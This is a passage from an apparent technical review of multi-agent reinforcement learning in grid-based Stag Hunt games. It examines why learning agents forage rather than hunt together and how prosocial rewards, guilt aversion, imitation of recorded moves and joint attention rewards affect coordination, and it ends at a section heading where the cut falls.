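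Whether the stag chases or flees changes how often agents experience each outcome. A chasing stag stays close to one of the agents. If it were always on that agent's square, a joint catch would happen whenever the partner was there too, which is about 1 step in 25 under random movement, compared with 1 in 625 for a motionless stag. The actual rate would be lower because the stag doesn't land on the agent at every step, but the chase should still produce many more lone attempts and joint catches. A fleeing stag should produce fewer of both.

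The two versions therefore probably fail for different reasons. With the chasing stag, agents have some evidence of the joint reward, but the fines outweigh it. With the fleeing stag, agents incur fewer fines and have fewer chances to learn to avoid the stag, yet they do worse. A lack of evidence of the joint reward explains this better than the fines for hunting alone do.

There is little evidence for this. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the fleeing stag in one sentence, without learning curves or counts of catches, and don't say whether the agents were prosocial. They add that the failure occurred "even for reasonably large gore penalties", which is puzzling because failure would be harder to explain with a small penalty. They may mean large values of g, which correspond to small penalties. Testing a version with no penalty would have settled the question.

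The chase also makes hunting easier for agents that have learned to stay together. Tang and colleagues, who used nearly the same game in 2021, found that some pairs trained under altered rewards walked to one corner and waited for the stag to reach them, which wouldn't work if the stag fled. The game has no "stay" action, but an agent that moves into a wall remains where it is. Better pairs met first, then walked toward the stag together.

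### What sharing does without a joint catch

To see how far prosocial rewards can go on the grid, treat each trip as a single choice between a plant worth 1 point and a stag worth 5 to each agent if they catch it together. The thresholds are:

| Fine for a lone attempt | Threshold at α = 0 | Threshold at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Equal weighting halves every threshold, but an agent that steps on the stag during random play finds its partner there only 4% of the time, which is still below all of them. Even without a fine, α would have to reach 0.8 for hunting to look better than foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep α at or below 0.5, so that an agent gives up reward only when its partner gains more than it loses.

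If a batch of experience contains no joint catch, mixing the rewards can't add one. Each agent receives its own fines and its partner's, all at half size, along with half-size rewards for plants, so it can't learn from that batch that arriving together would earn a reward of 5. Prosocial rewards can make a few catches count for more relative to foraging and keep a fine from overwhelming them, but something else has to produce those catches.

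Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that a low threshold isn't enough. They set both the value of a plant and the fine at 2 points. In a one-shot game, these payoffs give a threshold of 0.57 for selfish agents and 0.29 for agents that share rewards, so sharing should make hunting clearly risk-dominant. Yet agents with a shared reward earned significantly less than the best pairs produced by varying the payoffs during training. Tang and colleagues conclude that sharing is insufficient for complex games played over many steps, although they ran only three random seeds.

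### Four hunters and the problem of idle partners

Sharing did better in a four-player game from *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024). The grid holds four hares worth 1 point each and one stag worth 10, which the hunters split equally. To catch the stag, at least two agents must be on its square and choose "hunt" at the same time. An agent that tries alone is not penalized. Agents leave the game after a successful hunt.

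Selfish agents mostly learned to take hares, while agents trained on the group's average reward learned to hunt the stag. A stag caught by two hunters is worth five times as much as a hare to a selfish agent, and ten times as much with shared rewards, because each hunter also counts the other's half. Early joint catches were probably less rare than with two agents, since any of six pairs could make one, so there were some catches for which sharing could increase the reward.

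Sharing rewards also meant that an agent could receive reward while others did the hunting, so its reward was a poor guide to whether its own actions had helped. The researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem, and it left the prosocial group with a lower total reward than the study's best methods. Peysakhovich and Lerer had similarly warned that if an agent has little effect on what others earn, adding their rewards to its own mostly adds noise and slows learning. For example, if two agents' rewards are equally noisy and unrelated, averaging them halves the effect of an agent's own action but reduces the noise by only about 30%. The agent then needs twice as much experience to detect the same effect, and with four agents it needs four times as much.

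A second version of the four-player game had two stags and ended five steps after the first successful hunt. Even selfish agents learned to hunt stags in this version. The second stag makes joint catches easier to find and the new ending changes the incentives, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Prosocial agents did less well because an agent that hunts early leaves and receives nothing from later catches, so they tended to delay and sometimes ran out of time. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports the same delay in a similar game on an 8×8 grid among agents trained on the group's total reward.

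### Prosocial agents with selfish partners

Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if the game, or some part of it, isn't a Stag Hunt. They advise playing selfishly even in a Stag Hunt if the partner can't adapt well enough to learn to hunt.

The four-player experiments illustrate the second warning. In each, one trained agent played with three agents that always chased hares. Scores were scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible result and 0 is the worst result of any method tested. The selfish agent scored 1.00 and the prosocial agent 0.09.

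*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the partner does keep learning. It uses a two-player payoff table, played repeatedly, with h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = −1. The cooperative agent never sees its partner's reward. It predicts the partner's response to each action, estimates how much it would itself earn if the roles were reversed, and adds this estimate to its own expected reward. The partner is a selfish agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method.

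Two PPO agents earned 2 each by foraging. The agent that always cooperated averaged 2.9 and its PPO partner averaged 3.8, so both did better than the foragers. The cooperative agent's results varied widely between runs.

Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch temporarily to a hostile policy, which tries to lower the partner's reward, whenever the partner's actions were worth less to the agent than expected. The pair's combined reward rose to about 8, the maximum. Joint hunting is stable without retaliation, but here retaliation helped a selfish learner reach it. QMIX, the centralised method that optimises the combined reward, failed to reach the maximum on the same table.

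These agents could hunt at any time by choosing an action, so the experiment leaves out the search for the stag. The researchers also tried a 4×5 grid game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In that game, retaliation did no better than constant cooperation, and the researchers suggest that retaliation helps less when coordination is the main difficulty.

### Learning from a pair that already hunts

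If agents don't find the stag together on their own, a designer can show them how. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) tested this on an 8×8 grid with two plants worth 1 point and a stag worth 5 to each agent. An agent that tried to catch the stag alone received no reward and no penalty, but the stag moved to a new square.

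Independent agents failed to learn joint hunting in every run. This can't be explained by a fine for hunting alone, because there was none. A lone hunter only lost time it could have spent collecting plants. As a single choice, hunting is worthwhile if the partner is at the stag more than 1/5 of the time, but a randomly placed partner is there only 1/64 of the time. If both agents were placed at random, joint catches would occur about once in 4,096 steps, or once every 41 episodes of 100 steps.

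To train a pair that hunted, the researchers temporarily set the value of plants to 0 and paid an agent 0.1 points for stepping on the stag alone. Agents then learned to hunt together, so the neural network could represent the skill, but training with the original rewards had not produced it. Because both payoffs changed at once, it is unclear whether the attraction of the plants or the lack of reward for approaching the stag was the bigger obstacle.

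The next step was to train new agents under the original payoffs with a small set of recorded moves from the hunters. Each record contains a position of the board and the action that a hunter took there. Training increased

expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new agent takes the recorded action a in position s, and λ, set to 1, controls the weight on imitation. This is observationally augmented self-play. The imitation term pulls both agents toward the stag, and once they start catching it together, the ordinary reward reinforces hunting.

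With a moderate number of records, the new agents often learned to hunt, and when paired with an existing hunter they earned almost as much as two hunters who had trained together. Imitation alone did not produce good hunters. Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that, in a simplified learning process, correcting the agents' starting policies to match such records never shrinks the basin of attraction of the recorded behavior, and that some records enlarge it. The proof assumes that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply does too.

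This is strong evidence that missing experience can cause the failure, since examples of what to do were enough to overcome it without any change to the payoffs. But the method is limited as a general remedy because someone must already be hunting. It is meant to prepare an agent to join an existing group, and in this experiment the group existed only because the researchers had changed the payoffs.

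### Guilt about letting a partner down

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalized agents for disappointing their partners. After each episode, an agent estimates φ, the reward that its partner expected. If the partner received less, the agent's training reward becomes

own reward − θ × max(0, φ − partner's reward)

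where θ sets the strength of the guilt. To estimate φ, the agent tracks how likely its partner is to hunt and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to hunt. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning about another's beliefs theory of mind.

Their game has h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, so the ordinary threshold is 2/3. If φ = 2 and θ = 10, an agent that forages while its partner hunts values that outcome at 3 − 10 × 2 = −17. The other three payoffs stay the same, and the threshold drops to 2/23, or about 0.09. If φ is above 2, enough guilt eliminates joint foraging as an equilibrium. At φ = 2.5, θ must exceed 4. Guilt can do this only because c is larger than m, which means a forager benefits when its partner hunts. On Peysakhovich and Lerer's table, where c = m, no amount of guilt would remove joint foraging as an equilibrium, because switching to hunting doesn't help a partner who forages.

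The researchers tested their agents on a 4×4 grid with a moving stag, fixed hares and some obstacles. An episode ended when the agents caught the stag together, when either reached a hare, or when time ran out. Stepping on the stag alone carried no penalty, but an agent received nothing if its partner took a hare first. In one set of runs the agents started near the stag and far from the hares, and in another the distances were reversed.

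Selfish agents failed to learn to hunt together, whether they started near the stag or near the hares. When they started near the hares, they learned to catch hares very early in training. Guilt-averse agents learned to hunt together from both starting positions, and so did inequity-averse agents, which lose reward when the two players' rewards are unequal. These methods performed about equally well when agents started near the stag. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned faster than inequity-averse ones, and the guilt-averse agents that kept updating their estimate of the partner's beliefs learned fastest.

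Starting near the stag should make joint catches more common, so the selfish agents' failure from that position suggests that proximity alone wasn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many joint catches occurred early in training, which would help show whether the agents experienced too few of them or learned the wrong thing from them.

The guilt-averse agents also had information that ordinary learners lack. The formula for φ uses the whole payoff table, so the 4 points for a joint catch could influence an agent before it had ever caught the stag. After each episode, the agents also learned whether each of them had followed a cooperative policy. Guilt could therefore make hares less attractive from early in training, which would probably lengthen episodes and give the two agents more time to meet at the stag on the 16-square grid.

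Nguyen and colleagues also added guilt to agents that already received a bonus for exploration. In this game, two agents on a 10×10 island can collect small treasures or attack a dangerous beast for a much larger reward. With guilt added, they learned to attack the beast together sooner than with the exploration bonus alone. An agent counted as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once per episode, a much looser requirement than reaching a stag in the same step as a partner.

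## Eight versions of one small grid

In 2024, Yasir and colleagues studied the effect of the stag's movement much more fully than Peysakhovich and Lerer had. They made eight versions of a small grid game with identical payoffs, varying where the agents start, where the stag starts and how the stag moves. Agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time in five versions and almost always foraged in the other three, a difference that the payoffs can't explain.

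### One round per episode

The game adapts software from *The Evolution of Trust* (Nesterov-Rappoport, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that rebuilt Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid games for other researchers to use. Yasir and colleagues made each episode resemble one round of the payoff table, rather than letting agents collect plants and stags until time runs out. Each agent gets 25 points for a joint catch, 2 for a plant and −1 for stepping on the stag alone. A pair finishes the episode with 50 points in total if it hunts together and 4 if it forages, so an agent can't make up for a missed stag by gathering more plants.

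The agents start either in the two upper corners or on random squares, and the stag starts either in the center or on a random square. The stag moves either toward the nearest agent or in a random direction. Both agents can see where everything is.

| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | Result for independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Center | Toward nearest agent | Some joint hunting |
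| Random | Center | Toward nearest agent | Some joint hunting |
| Corners | Random | Toward nearest agent | Some joint hunting |
| Random | Random | Toward nearest agent | Some joint hunting |
| Corners | Random | Randomly | Some joint hunting |
| Corners | Center | Randomly | Foraging |
| Random | Center | Randomly | Foraging |
| Random | Random | Randomly | Foraging |

The independent learners used PPO. Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs in each version for 1,000 iterations of 4,000 steps, or 4 million steps per pair. They judged the outcome by the pair's average reward, since it can exceed 4 only if the agents sometimes catch the stag together. In the five successful versions, the average stayed well above 4 but never settled at 50. In the other three, it rarely exceeded 4.

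Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, particularly the uncertainty that a randomly moving stag creates. But the number of random features predicts failure poorly. The version whose only random feature was the stag's movement failed, while two versions with two random features succeeded. The stag's behavior matters more. A stag that chases the nearest agent will come to any pair that stays together, whereas both agents have to follow a wandering stag and reach it in the same step.

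One version with a wandering stag did succeed. In it, the agents start in the corners and the stag starts at a random position. This may sometimes put the stag within easy reach of both agents and give them a few early catches, but nobody has tested this. The success may also have depended on one or two lucky runs. If one pair always hunted and the other four always foraged, the average would be 13.2, well above 4.

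Five runs are few for this kind of comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves differed significantly. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends ten runs for work with several agents. The failures of Yasir and colleagues' agents are more convincing together than separately. If each pair had a 20% chance of learning to hunt, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time, but fifteen in a row only about 4%.

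### One controller for both agents

Yasir and colleagues also trained a single PPO policy to control both agents and maximize their combined reward. It ended up foraging in the same three versions. In the other five, its results varied more from run to run than those of the independent learners. Even in the version where the agents and stag start in fixed places and the stag chases the agents, different runs produced very different strategies.

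They take this variation as a sign that independent agents are needed to deal with the social dilemma. But a single controller faces no social dilemma, because it moves the partner too. Its task is an ordinary search problem, with a small reward that is easy to find and a large one that takes coordinated movement to reach. Distrust between agents therefore can't be the reason it failed.

Early penalties could still have affected the controller. Suppose both agents are on random squares of a 25-square grid. When the controller moves one agent onto the stag, the other is there one time in 25. The team gains 50 points if it is and loses 1 if it isn't, for an average gain of just over 1 point. So the stag is worth visiting even during random play, but a plant gives 2 points every time. The controller has to learn to bring both agents to the stag before hunting looks better than foraging.

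### Teaching the hunt first

To find out whether agents could hunt at all in the three failed versions, Yasir and colleagues trained new pairs in two stages. For the first 500 iterations, plants were worth nothing and every step carried a penalty of 0.5 points. A joint catch still earned 25 points, and a lone attempt still lost 1. For the next 500 iterations, the agents played the original game, with 2 points for a plant and no penalty per step.

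In all three versions, the agents learned to hunt, and in the second stage they kept hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers. They trained for no longer in total than the pairs that had failed. Joint hunting is therefore possible even when the stag wanders and the agents have no memory of earlier moves. Once agents know how to hunt, they can also keep doing it under the original payoffs, at least for the 2 million steps of the second stage.

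In the first stage, the agents discovered joint hunting while a lone attempt still lost an agent a full point, so the fine alone wasn't enough to stop them. The more likely obstacle is the plants, which give an agent a reliable reward without its partner. The penalty per step complicates this, because it discouraged waiting and made the 1-point fine relatively less important. Yasir and colleagues changed the plants and the step penalty together and didn't test either separately.

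If we consider only hunting and foraging, joint foraging is still an equilibrium in the first stage, although they describe that stage as having a purely cooperative equilibrium. When one agent forages, the other gets 0 by foraging too and −1 by hunting alone. Removing the plant reward does lower the hunting threshold, from 3/26 to 1/26 (about 4%).

On a 25-square grid, that small change could matter a great deal. During random play, an agent that steps on the stag finds its partner there 4% of the time. This is slightly more than the 3.8% it needs in the first stage but much less than the 11.5% it needs in the original game. The penalty per step gives it another reason to finish the hunt.

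Earlier training can also teach agents to avoid cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a curriculum that emphasized games whose equilibrium is defection lowered language-model agents' performance by 27%.

### Foraging is not the risk-dominant choice

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the failed pairs settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning joint foraging, but joint foraging is not risk-dominant with these payoffs. The error matters because the label implies that the agents foraged to avoid the risk of hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer also use the label for joint foraging in their general description of the Stag Hunt.

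With h = 25, c = m = 2 and g = −1, the hunting threshold is

p* = (2 − (−1)) / ((25 − 2) + (2 − (−1))) = 3/26 ≈ 0.115

An agent should therefore hunt if it estimates at least a 12% chance that its partner will hunt. If the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting earns 12 points on average and foraging earns 2. Joint hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant by the standard definition, which Mohammadi and colleagues also use.

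They call joint foraging the maximin equilibrium, meaning that each player's action has the best worst case. A forager always gets 2 points, while a hunter may lose 1. Foraging is safe in that sense, but that doesn't make it the better option when a player is unsure what the partner will do.

The theory behind the label predicts hunting here. If two players' starting beliefs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both start above the threshold in 78% of pairs and both start below it in about 1%. In a population of 100 whose members occasionally make mistakes, hunting becomes the better reply once just 12 foragers hunt by mistake. For the population to switch from hunting to foraging, 89 hunters would have to forage by mistake.

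Strong risk aversion could reverse this. In Mohammadi and colleagues' formula, the threshold reaches 1/2 at a β of about −0.23. An agent with that β would value a coin toss between 25 points and nothing at about 3 points. Risk aversion determines the outcome in the 9×9 Stag Hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), where the most risk-averse agents forage and the least risk-averse hunt. Yasir and colleagues' agents had no risk aversion built in, because standard PPO maximizes average reward.

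### Payoffs measured on the grid

Points per catch can be misleading if agents often fail to make the catch. Yasir and colleagues therefore used Leibo and colleagues' method to build empirical payoff tables for the three failed versions. The hunters came from the two-stage training and the foragers from the original runs. Each payoff is an average over 5,000 episodes. The last column below gives each player's hunting threshold.

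| Version with a wandering stag | Player | Both hunt (h) | Hunts alone (g) | Forages alone (c) | Both forage (m) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starts | 1 | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10.1% |
| Fixed starts | 2 | 15.26 | 0.24 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 11.6% |
| Random agent starts | 1 | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14.4% |
| Random agent starts | 2 | 10.81 | 0.59 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 12.7% |
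| All starts random | 1 | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19.2% |
| All starts random | 2 | 8.37 | 0.33 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 19.2% |

Two trained hunters scored much less than 25 points each, so they often missed the stag, and these misses raise the threshold. If an episode without a catch gives the pair 0 to 4 points in total, they caught the stag in roughly 60% of episodes with fixed starts, 40% with random agent starts and 30% with all starts random.

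A hunter paired with a forager earned between 0.24 and 0.59 points on average, not the −1 that the rules might suggest. Some of these hunters must have taken a plant or stayed off the stag in many episodes. The higher earnings lower the threshold, so the two effects partly cancel. Even in the hardest version, an agent should hunt if there is about a 1 in 5 chance that its partner is a trained hunter.

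Because the two players' payoffs differ slightly, testing for risk dominance means multiplying their losses from abandoning joint hunting and comparing the result with the same product for joint foraging. When all starts are random, the products are about 42 for hunting and 2.4 for foraging, and the gap is even wider in the other two versions. Joint hunting is therefore risk-dominant on the measured payoffs too.

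Yasir and colleagues' claim that joint foraging is an equilibrium is better supported, although their own argument for it is weak. They point out that two foragers earn slightly less than 2 points each and infer that any deviation must have lowered their reward. But a score just under 2 mainly shows that they nearly always took a plant. The mixed pairings provide better evidence, since replacing one forager with a trained hunter cuts that player's reward from about 1.9 to about 0.4. This comparison tests only one alternative, though, and a policy that approached the stag but turned back for a plant if the partner didn't follow might lose very little.

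### How strong is the case for discovery?

The experiments suggest that the agents failed because joint hunting was hard to discover, rather than because it wasn't worth the risk. Changing how the stag moved changed the outcome, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The single controller failed in the same versions as the independent learners, and agents that had already learned to hunt together kept doing so under the original payoffs.

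The fine also contributes little to the threshold, which would fall only from 11.5% to 8% without it, because most of what a lone hunter loses is the plant it could have taken. Nesterov-Rappoport's thesis reports two training runs in which the agents used deep Q-learning, a value-based method with a neural network, and the stag chased them. With a fine of 0.5 points, the agents hunted only occasionally. With a fine of 1 point, they began to seek out the stag halfway through training. One run at each fine is far too little to conclude that a larger fine helps, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if fines were the main obstacle to hunting.

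The problem of "discovery" was probably that the agents caught the stag together too rarely to learn to arrive together before they had learned to go for the plants, which, as Nesterov-Rappoport notes, agents find almost immediately. With random positions on 25 squares, a single batch of 4,000 steps would contain about six joint catches and 300 lone attempts. The real number of joint catches could be much lower, because every new episode returns the agents to their starting positions, but it would be surprising if there had been none over millions of steps.

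Yasir and colleagues don't report how many joint catches happened early in training, so this is an inference. If the failed pairs had caught the stag hundreds of times before giving up on it, the explanation would have to be in how they learned from those catches.

The way the agents explored is another reason for caution. PPO explores by sampling moves from its current policy, and designers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several moves. Yasir and colleagues set this bonus to zero in the main runs, so once an agent began to prefer plants, nothing in its training reward encouraged it to keep trying other moves. The failures may therefore be due as much to these settings as to the wandering stag.

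For each failed version, the researchers ran five trials with different values for seven training parameters, including an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.3. They then trained agents with the best settings for 12,000 iterations, or 48 million steps, and the agents still foraged. This makes it unlikely that the original runs failed only because they were too short.

It is weaker evidence about exploration, because five trials can cover very few combinations of seven parameters. The researchers also picked the trial with the highest reward. If none of the five had learned to hunt, they would have chosen the settings that produced the best foragers.

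More randomness isn't always better. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that a high entropy bonus can lower the rewards of agents that trained together, although making their policies less random after training often recovers the loss. Random moves would be especially harmful to two hunters who must reach a moving stag in the same step. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' actions change the environment, and finds that an intermediate amount of exploration enlarged cooperation's basin of attraction and removed the stable outcome in which both players defect.

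An exploration schedule might suit the stag grid better than a constant bonus. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) starts with a period of strong exploration, on the grounds that agents can't regret actions they have never tried, then gradually reduces the randomness so they can settle on a coordinated policy. Yasir and colleagues didn't test a schedule like this.

A more direct test would vary how easily the agents meet the stag and count their early joint catches. In the grid from *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, this could be done by changing the probability that the stag moves toward the nearest agent at each step. Lowering that probability should make early catches rarer. If discovery is the obstacle, agents should stop learning to hunt once catches become rare enough, even with no fine for a lone attempt.

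## Rewarding agents for attending to the same thing

If agents forage because they seldom reach the stag together, a designer can try to make their exploration less independent. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* by adding an intrinsic reward to the game's own points during training. Agents earn it for attending to the same parts of the grid at the same moment, on the theory that two agents attending to the stag together are more likely to act on it together. In their grid version of the Stag Hunt, agents with this reward learned to hunt, while agents without it only foraged.

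### What coordinated visits would change

Suppose each agent is on the stag's square in a fraction q of steps. Let ρ be the correlation between their visits, which is 0 if they move independently and 1 if they always visit together. The probability that both are there is

q² + ρ·q(1 − q)

and an agent that steps on the stag finds its partner there with probability q + ρ(1 − q).

Under random movement on 25 squares, q is 1/25, so if the agents move independently, one that reaches the stag finds its partner there 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 13.6% and makes joint catches 3.4 times as common, although neither agent visits the stag more often. A correlation of 1/6 raises it to 20%, which is the hunting threshold when a stag is worth 5 points to each agent, a plant is worth 1 and a lone attempt carries no fine.

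Coordinated visits would therefore help whichever explanation for foraging is right. The agents would see the joint reward more often, and a larger share of their visits to the stag would succeed.

Shared attention would give two hunters the same target and leave each free to take its own route, whereas the shared random seed in Bharadwaj and colleagues' fishery made every agent take the same action.

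### Joint attention in people

In psychology, two people are in joint attention when both attend to a thing and both know that they both do, according to Tomasello (2022) in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*. Looking at the same object is not enough, so a group that turns toward a loud noise doesn't qualify.

In a Stag Hunt, it can matter whether players make eye contact or only look at the same thing. In *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game* (Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), four-year-olds played with an adult. Each player could collect a plain sticker alone or try for a better prize, which they got only if both tried for it. A screen hid the adult's choice. When the adult looked at the prizes, made eye contact with the child and smiled, 19 of 23 children tried for the better prize on the first test round. When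 the adult looked only at the prizes, 11 of 23 did. *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children* (Siposova et al.) found that children also protested if a partner gave them a communicative look and then didn't cooperate.

These children already knew what the better prize was and how to get it, so they only had to decide whether to trust the adult. Untrained agents on a grid also have to discover the prize. The agents that Lee and colleagues trained never see what their partner is attending to, so they are more like the children whose partner looked only at the prizes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism isn't equivalent to human joint attention.

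### How the agent attends

Each agent sees the whole board as a grid of cells, with codes for the type and color of any object in a cell. It also knows its own position and the direction it faces. At every step, its neural network does the following:

1. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over the board, turns each cell and its neighbors into 64 numbers called features. The network then appends eight fixed numbers that encode the cell's position.
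2. The network has four attention heads, each of which can concentrate on different cells. For every head, it computes a key and a value for each cell. The key helps determine how much weight the cell gets, and the value is the information that the head passes on.
3. A memory network called an LSTM supplies a query for each head, based on what the agent has seen up to the previous step. The head multiplies the query and a cell's key number by number and adds up the results to get the cell's score.
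4. A softmax function converts the scores into weights. A cell's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all cells, so every weight is positive and each head's weights sum to one over the grid.
5. Each head adds up the cells' values in proportion to their weights. The LSTM takes these four sums, together with the agent's position and direction, and its output determines the next move.

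With only two cells, scores that differ by 2.2 would produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The rest of the network receives weighted sums instead of the full board, so a head that spreads its weight evenly passes on little information about any one object. This gives the agent an incentive to concentrate its attention on what matters for its next move.

Averaging the four heads' weights gives a single attention map for the agent, which also sums to one over the grid.

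### The reward for matching maps

Lee and colleagues measure the difference between two maps P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/M(x)]

where M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all cells. *VAttnPO* (2026), which uses the same measure to compare a model's attention to parts of an image with a reference map, points out that it is symmetric, always finite and never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

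Take a grid of two cells, with a stag in the first and a berry in the second. One agent's map is (0.9, 0.1) and the other's is (0.1, 0.9), so M is (0.5, 0.5). For the first agent, the sum is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The second agent's sum is the same by symmetry, so the maps diverge by about 0.37 nats. Identical maps diverge by 0.

The joint attention reward is minus the sum of these divergences over all pairs of agents, so it is never greater than zero. Every agent receives the same reward, which is multiplied by a weight, β, and added to the agent's own points. Lee and colleagues start β at 0, because the maps are noisy at first, and raise it steadily to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps.

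Their formula counts each pair twice, once in each order. With two agents and β at its full value, the cost of mismatched attention is:

| First agent's map | Second agent's map | Divergence (nats) | Cost per step (points) | Steps needed to lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | – |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.002 | about 2,460 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.007 | about 680 |
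| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.014 | about 360 |

Even if the agents' attention disagreed totally, the penalty would take about 360 steps to add up to the value of a single stag. The penalty is larger relative to what agents earn from stags before they learn to hunt. If their positions are random on 25 squares and both must be on the stag to catch it, each agent earns an average of 0.008 points per step from joint catches worth 5 points. The penalty for mismatched attention can exceed that, and it applies at every step.

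The reward barely changes whether hunting or foraging earns more. Suppose a trip to a stag or a berry takes ten steps, and the two agents' maps disagree completely whenever they go to different places. Each agent then loses 0.14 points on a trip with mismatched attention. The hunting threshold falls from 20% to 19.5% if two foragers go to different berries, but rises to 21.6% if they go to the same area, because their maps match. A reward this small is unlikely to help by raising the return from hunting, so any large benefit must come from changing what the agents experience during training.

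PPO treats the term as part of the reward, so training makes an agent more likely to repeat moves that led to matching maps, but doesn't directly push the two maps together. Lee and colleagues chose this approach so that agents could let their attention diverge for a while if that earned more points.

Computing the reward requires every agent's attention map, so the method is a form of centralised training. The reward adds little computation because the agents already produce these maps, whereas rewarding agents for influencing their partners' actions requires many extra runs of the networks.

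### Berries for the baselines, stags for the others

The StagHunt grid contains berries, worth 1 point to the agent that collects them, and stags, worth 5 points to both agents. To catch a stag, one agent must stand next to it while the other collects it. The game generates a new layout for every episode.

Lee and colleagues compared agents that received the joint attention reward with three baselines:

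- **Independent PPO:** agents with convolutional layers and an LSTM but no attention heads.
- **Attention without the reward:** agents with the full attention network, each training only on its own points.
- **MADDPG:** a widely used method of centralised training, in which a value estimate based on all agents' observations and actions guides each agent's learning.

Five sets of agents were trained for each method. Training paused every 3,000 episodes for ten test episodes, in which each agent always took the action it rated best.

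The agents with the joint attention reward learned to catch stags, while all three baselines collected only berries. The second baseline is the most informative comparison because its agents had the same network and lacked only the reward, so better vision or memory can't explain the difference.

MADDPG's failure also fits the earlier evidence that centralised training isn't enough when joint catches are rare, but the comparison may have been unfair. Lee and colleagues used MADDPG's default settings but tuned their own agents over many combinations, including reward weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 and ramps from 1,000 to 1 million steps. They don't report how well the other weights and ramps worked, so it's unclear how carefully a designer would have to choose them.

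They also tested trained agents on altered grids without further training, running the best set of agents from each method for 30 episodes per test. On a grid with only stags, the joint attention agents did much better than the rest. On a grid with only berries, they did worse than the baselines, which had learned to ignore stags and specialize in berries. Both results confirm that the two groups had learned different strategies. The all-stag test doesn't show that the baselines couldn't learn to hunt stags on a grid without berries, because they weren't trained on one.

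### Meeting up and gathering coins

Two other grid games help show when the reward is useful. In Meetup, three agents must gather at one of three landmarks. At each step, an agent earns points for moving closer to the landmark currently nearest to the group as a whole, and all three get a bonus of 1 point when they are next to the same landmark. The joint attention reward significantly improved their coordination. The trained agents attended mainly to one another and to the landmark where they were meeting. In this game, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with two similar measures made no significant difference.

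Meetup is weaker evidence about discovery than StagHunt. Its agents earn points for each step in the right direction, so they can learn that arriving together is worthwhile before they have done it. They still have to agree on a landmark, which is difficult because the best one can change as they move.

In ColorGather, agents earn points for collecting coins of whichever color the group has collected most. The joint attention reward made no difference here. An agent loses nothing by picking up the wrong color, so it can do well by taking nearby coins and ignoring the other agents. Agents attended mostly to the area around themselves, with or without the reward.

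Attention agents without the reward already beat both independent PPO and MADDPG in these experiments. Lee and colleagues' main result, that joint attention outperforms MADDPG in all three games, is therefore partly due to the network itself, and in ColorGather entirely due to it.

In some tasks, agents should attend to different things. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, gave agents a model of their own attention instead of rewarding them for attending to the same thing, and their preliminary results suggest that this can help agents work together. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that such a model helped two agents paint a scene together. Because that task penalized overlap, the painters did best by attending to different areas, and a reward for matching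 attention maps would have worked against them. Such a reward would also work against two foragers, since only one of them can collect a given berry.

### Did shared attention cause the catches?

The reward clearly made a difference in StagHunt, but there are several possible reasons why.

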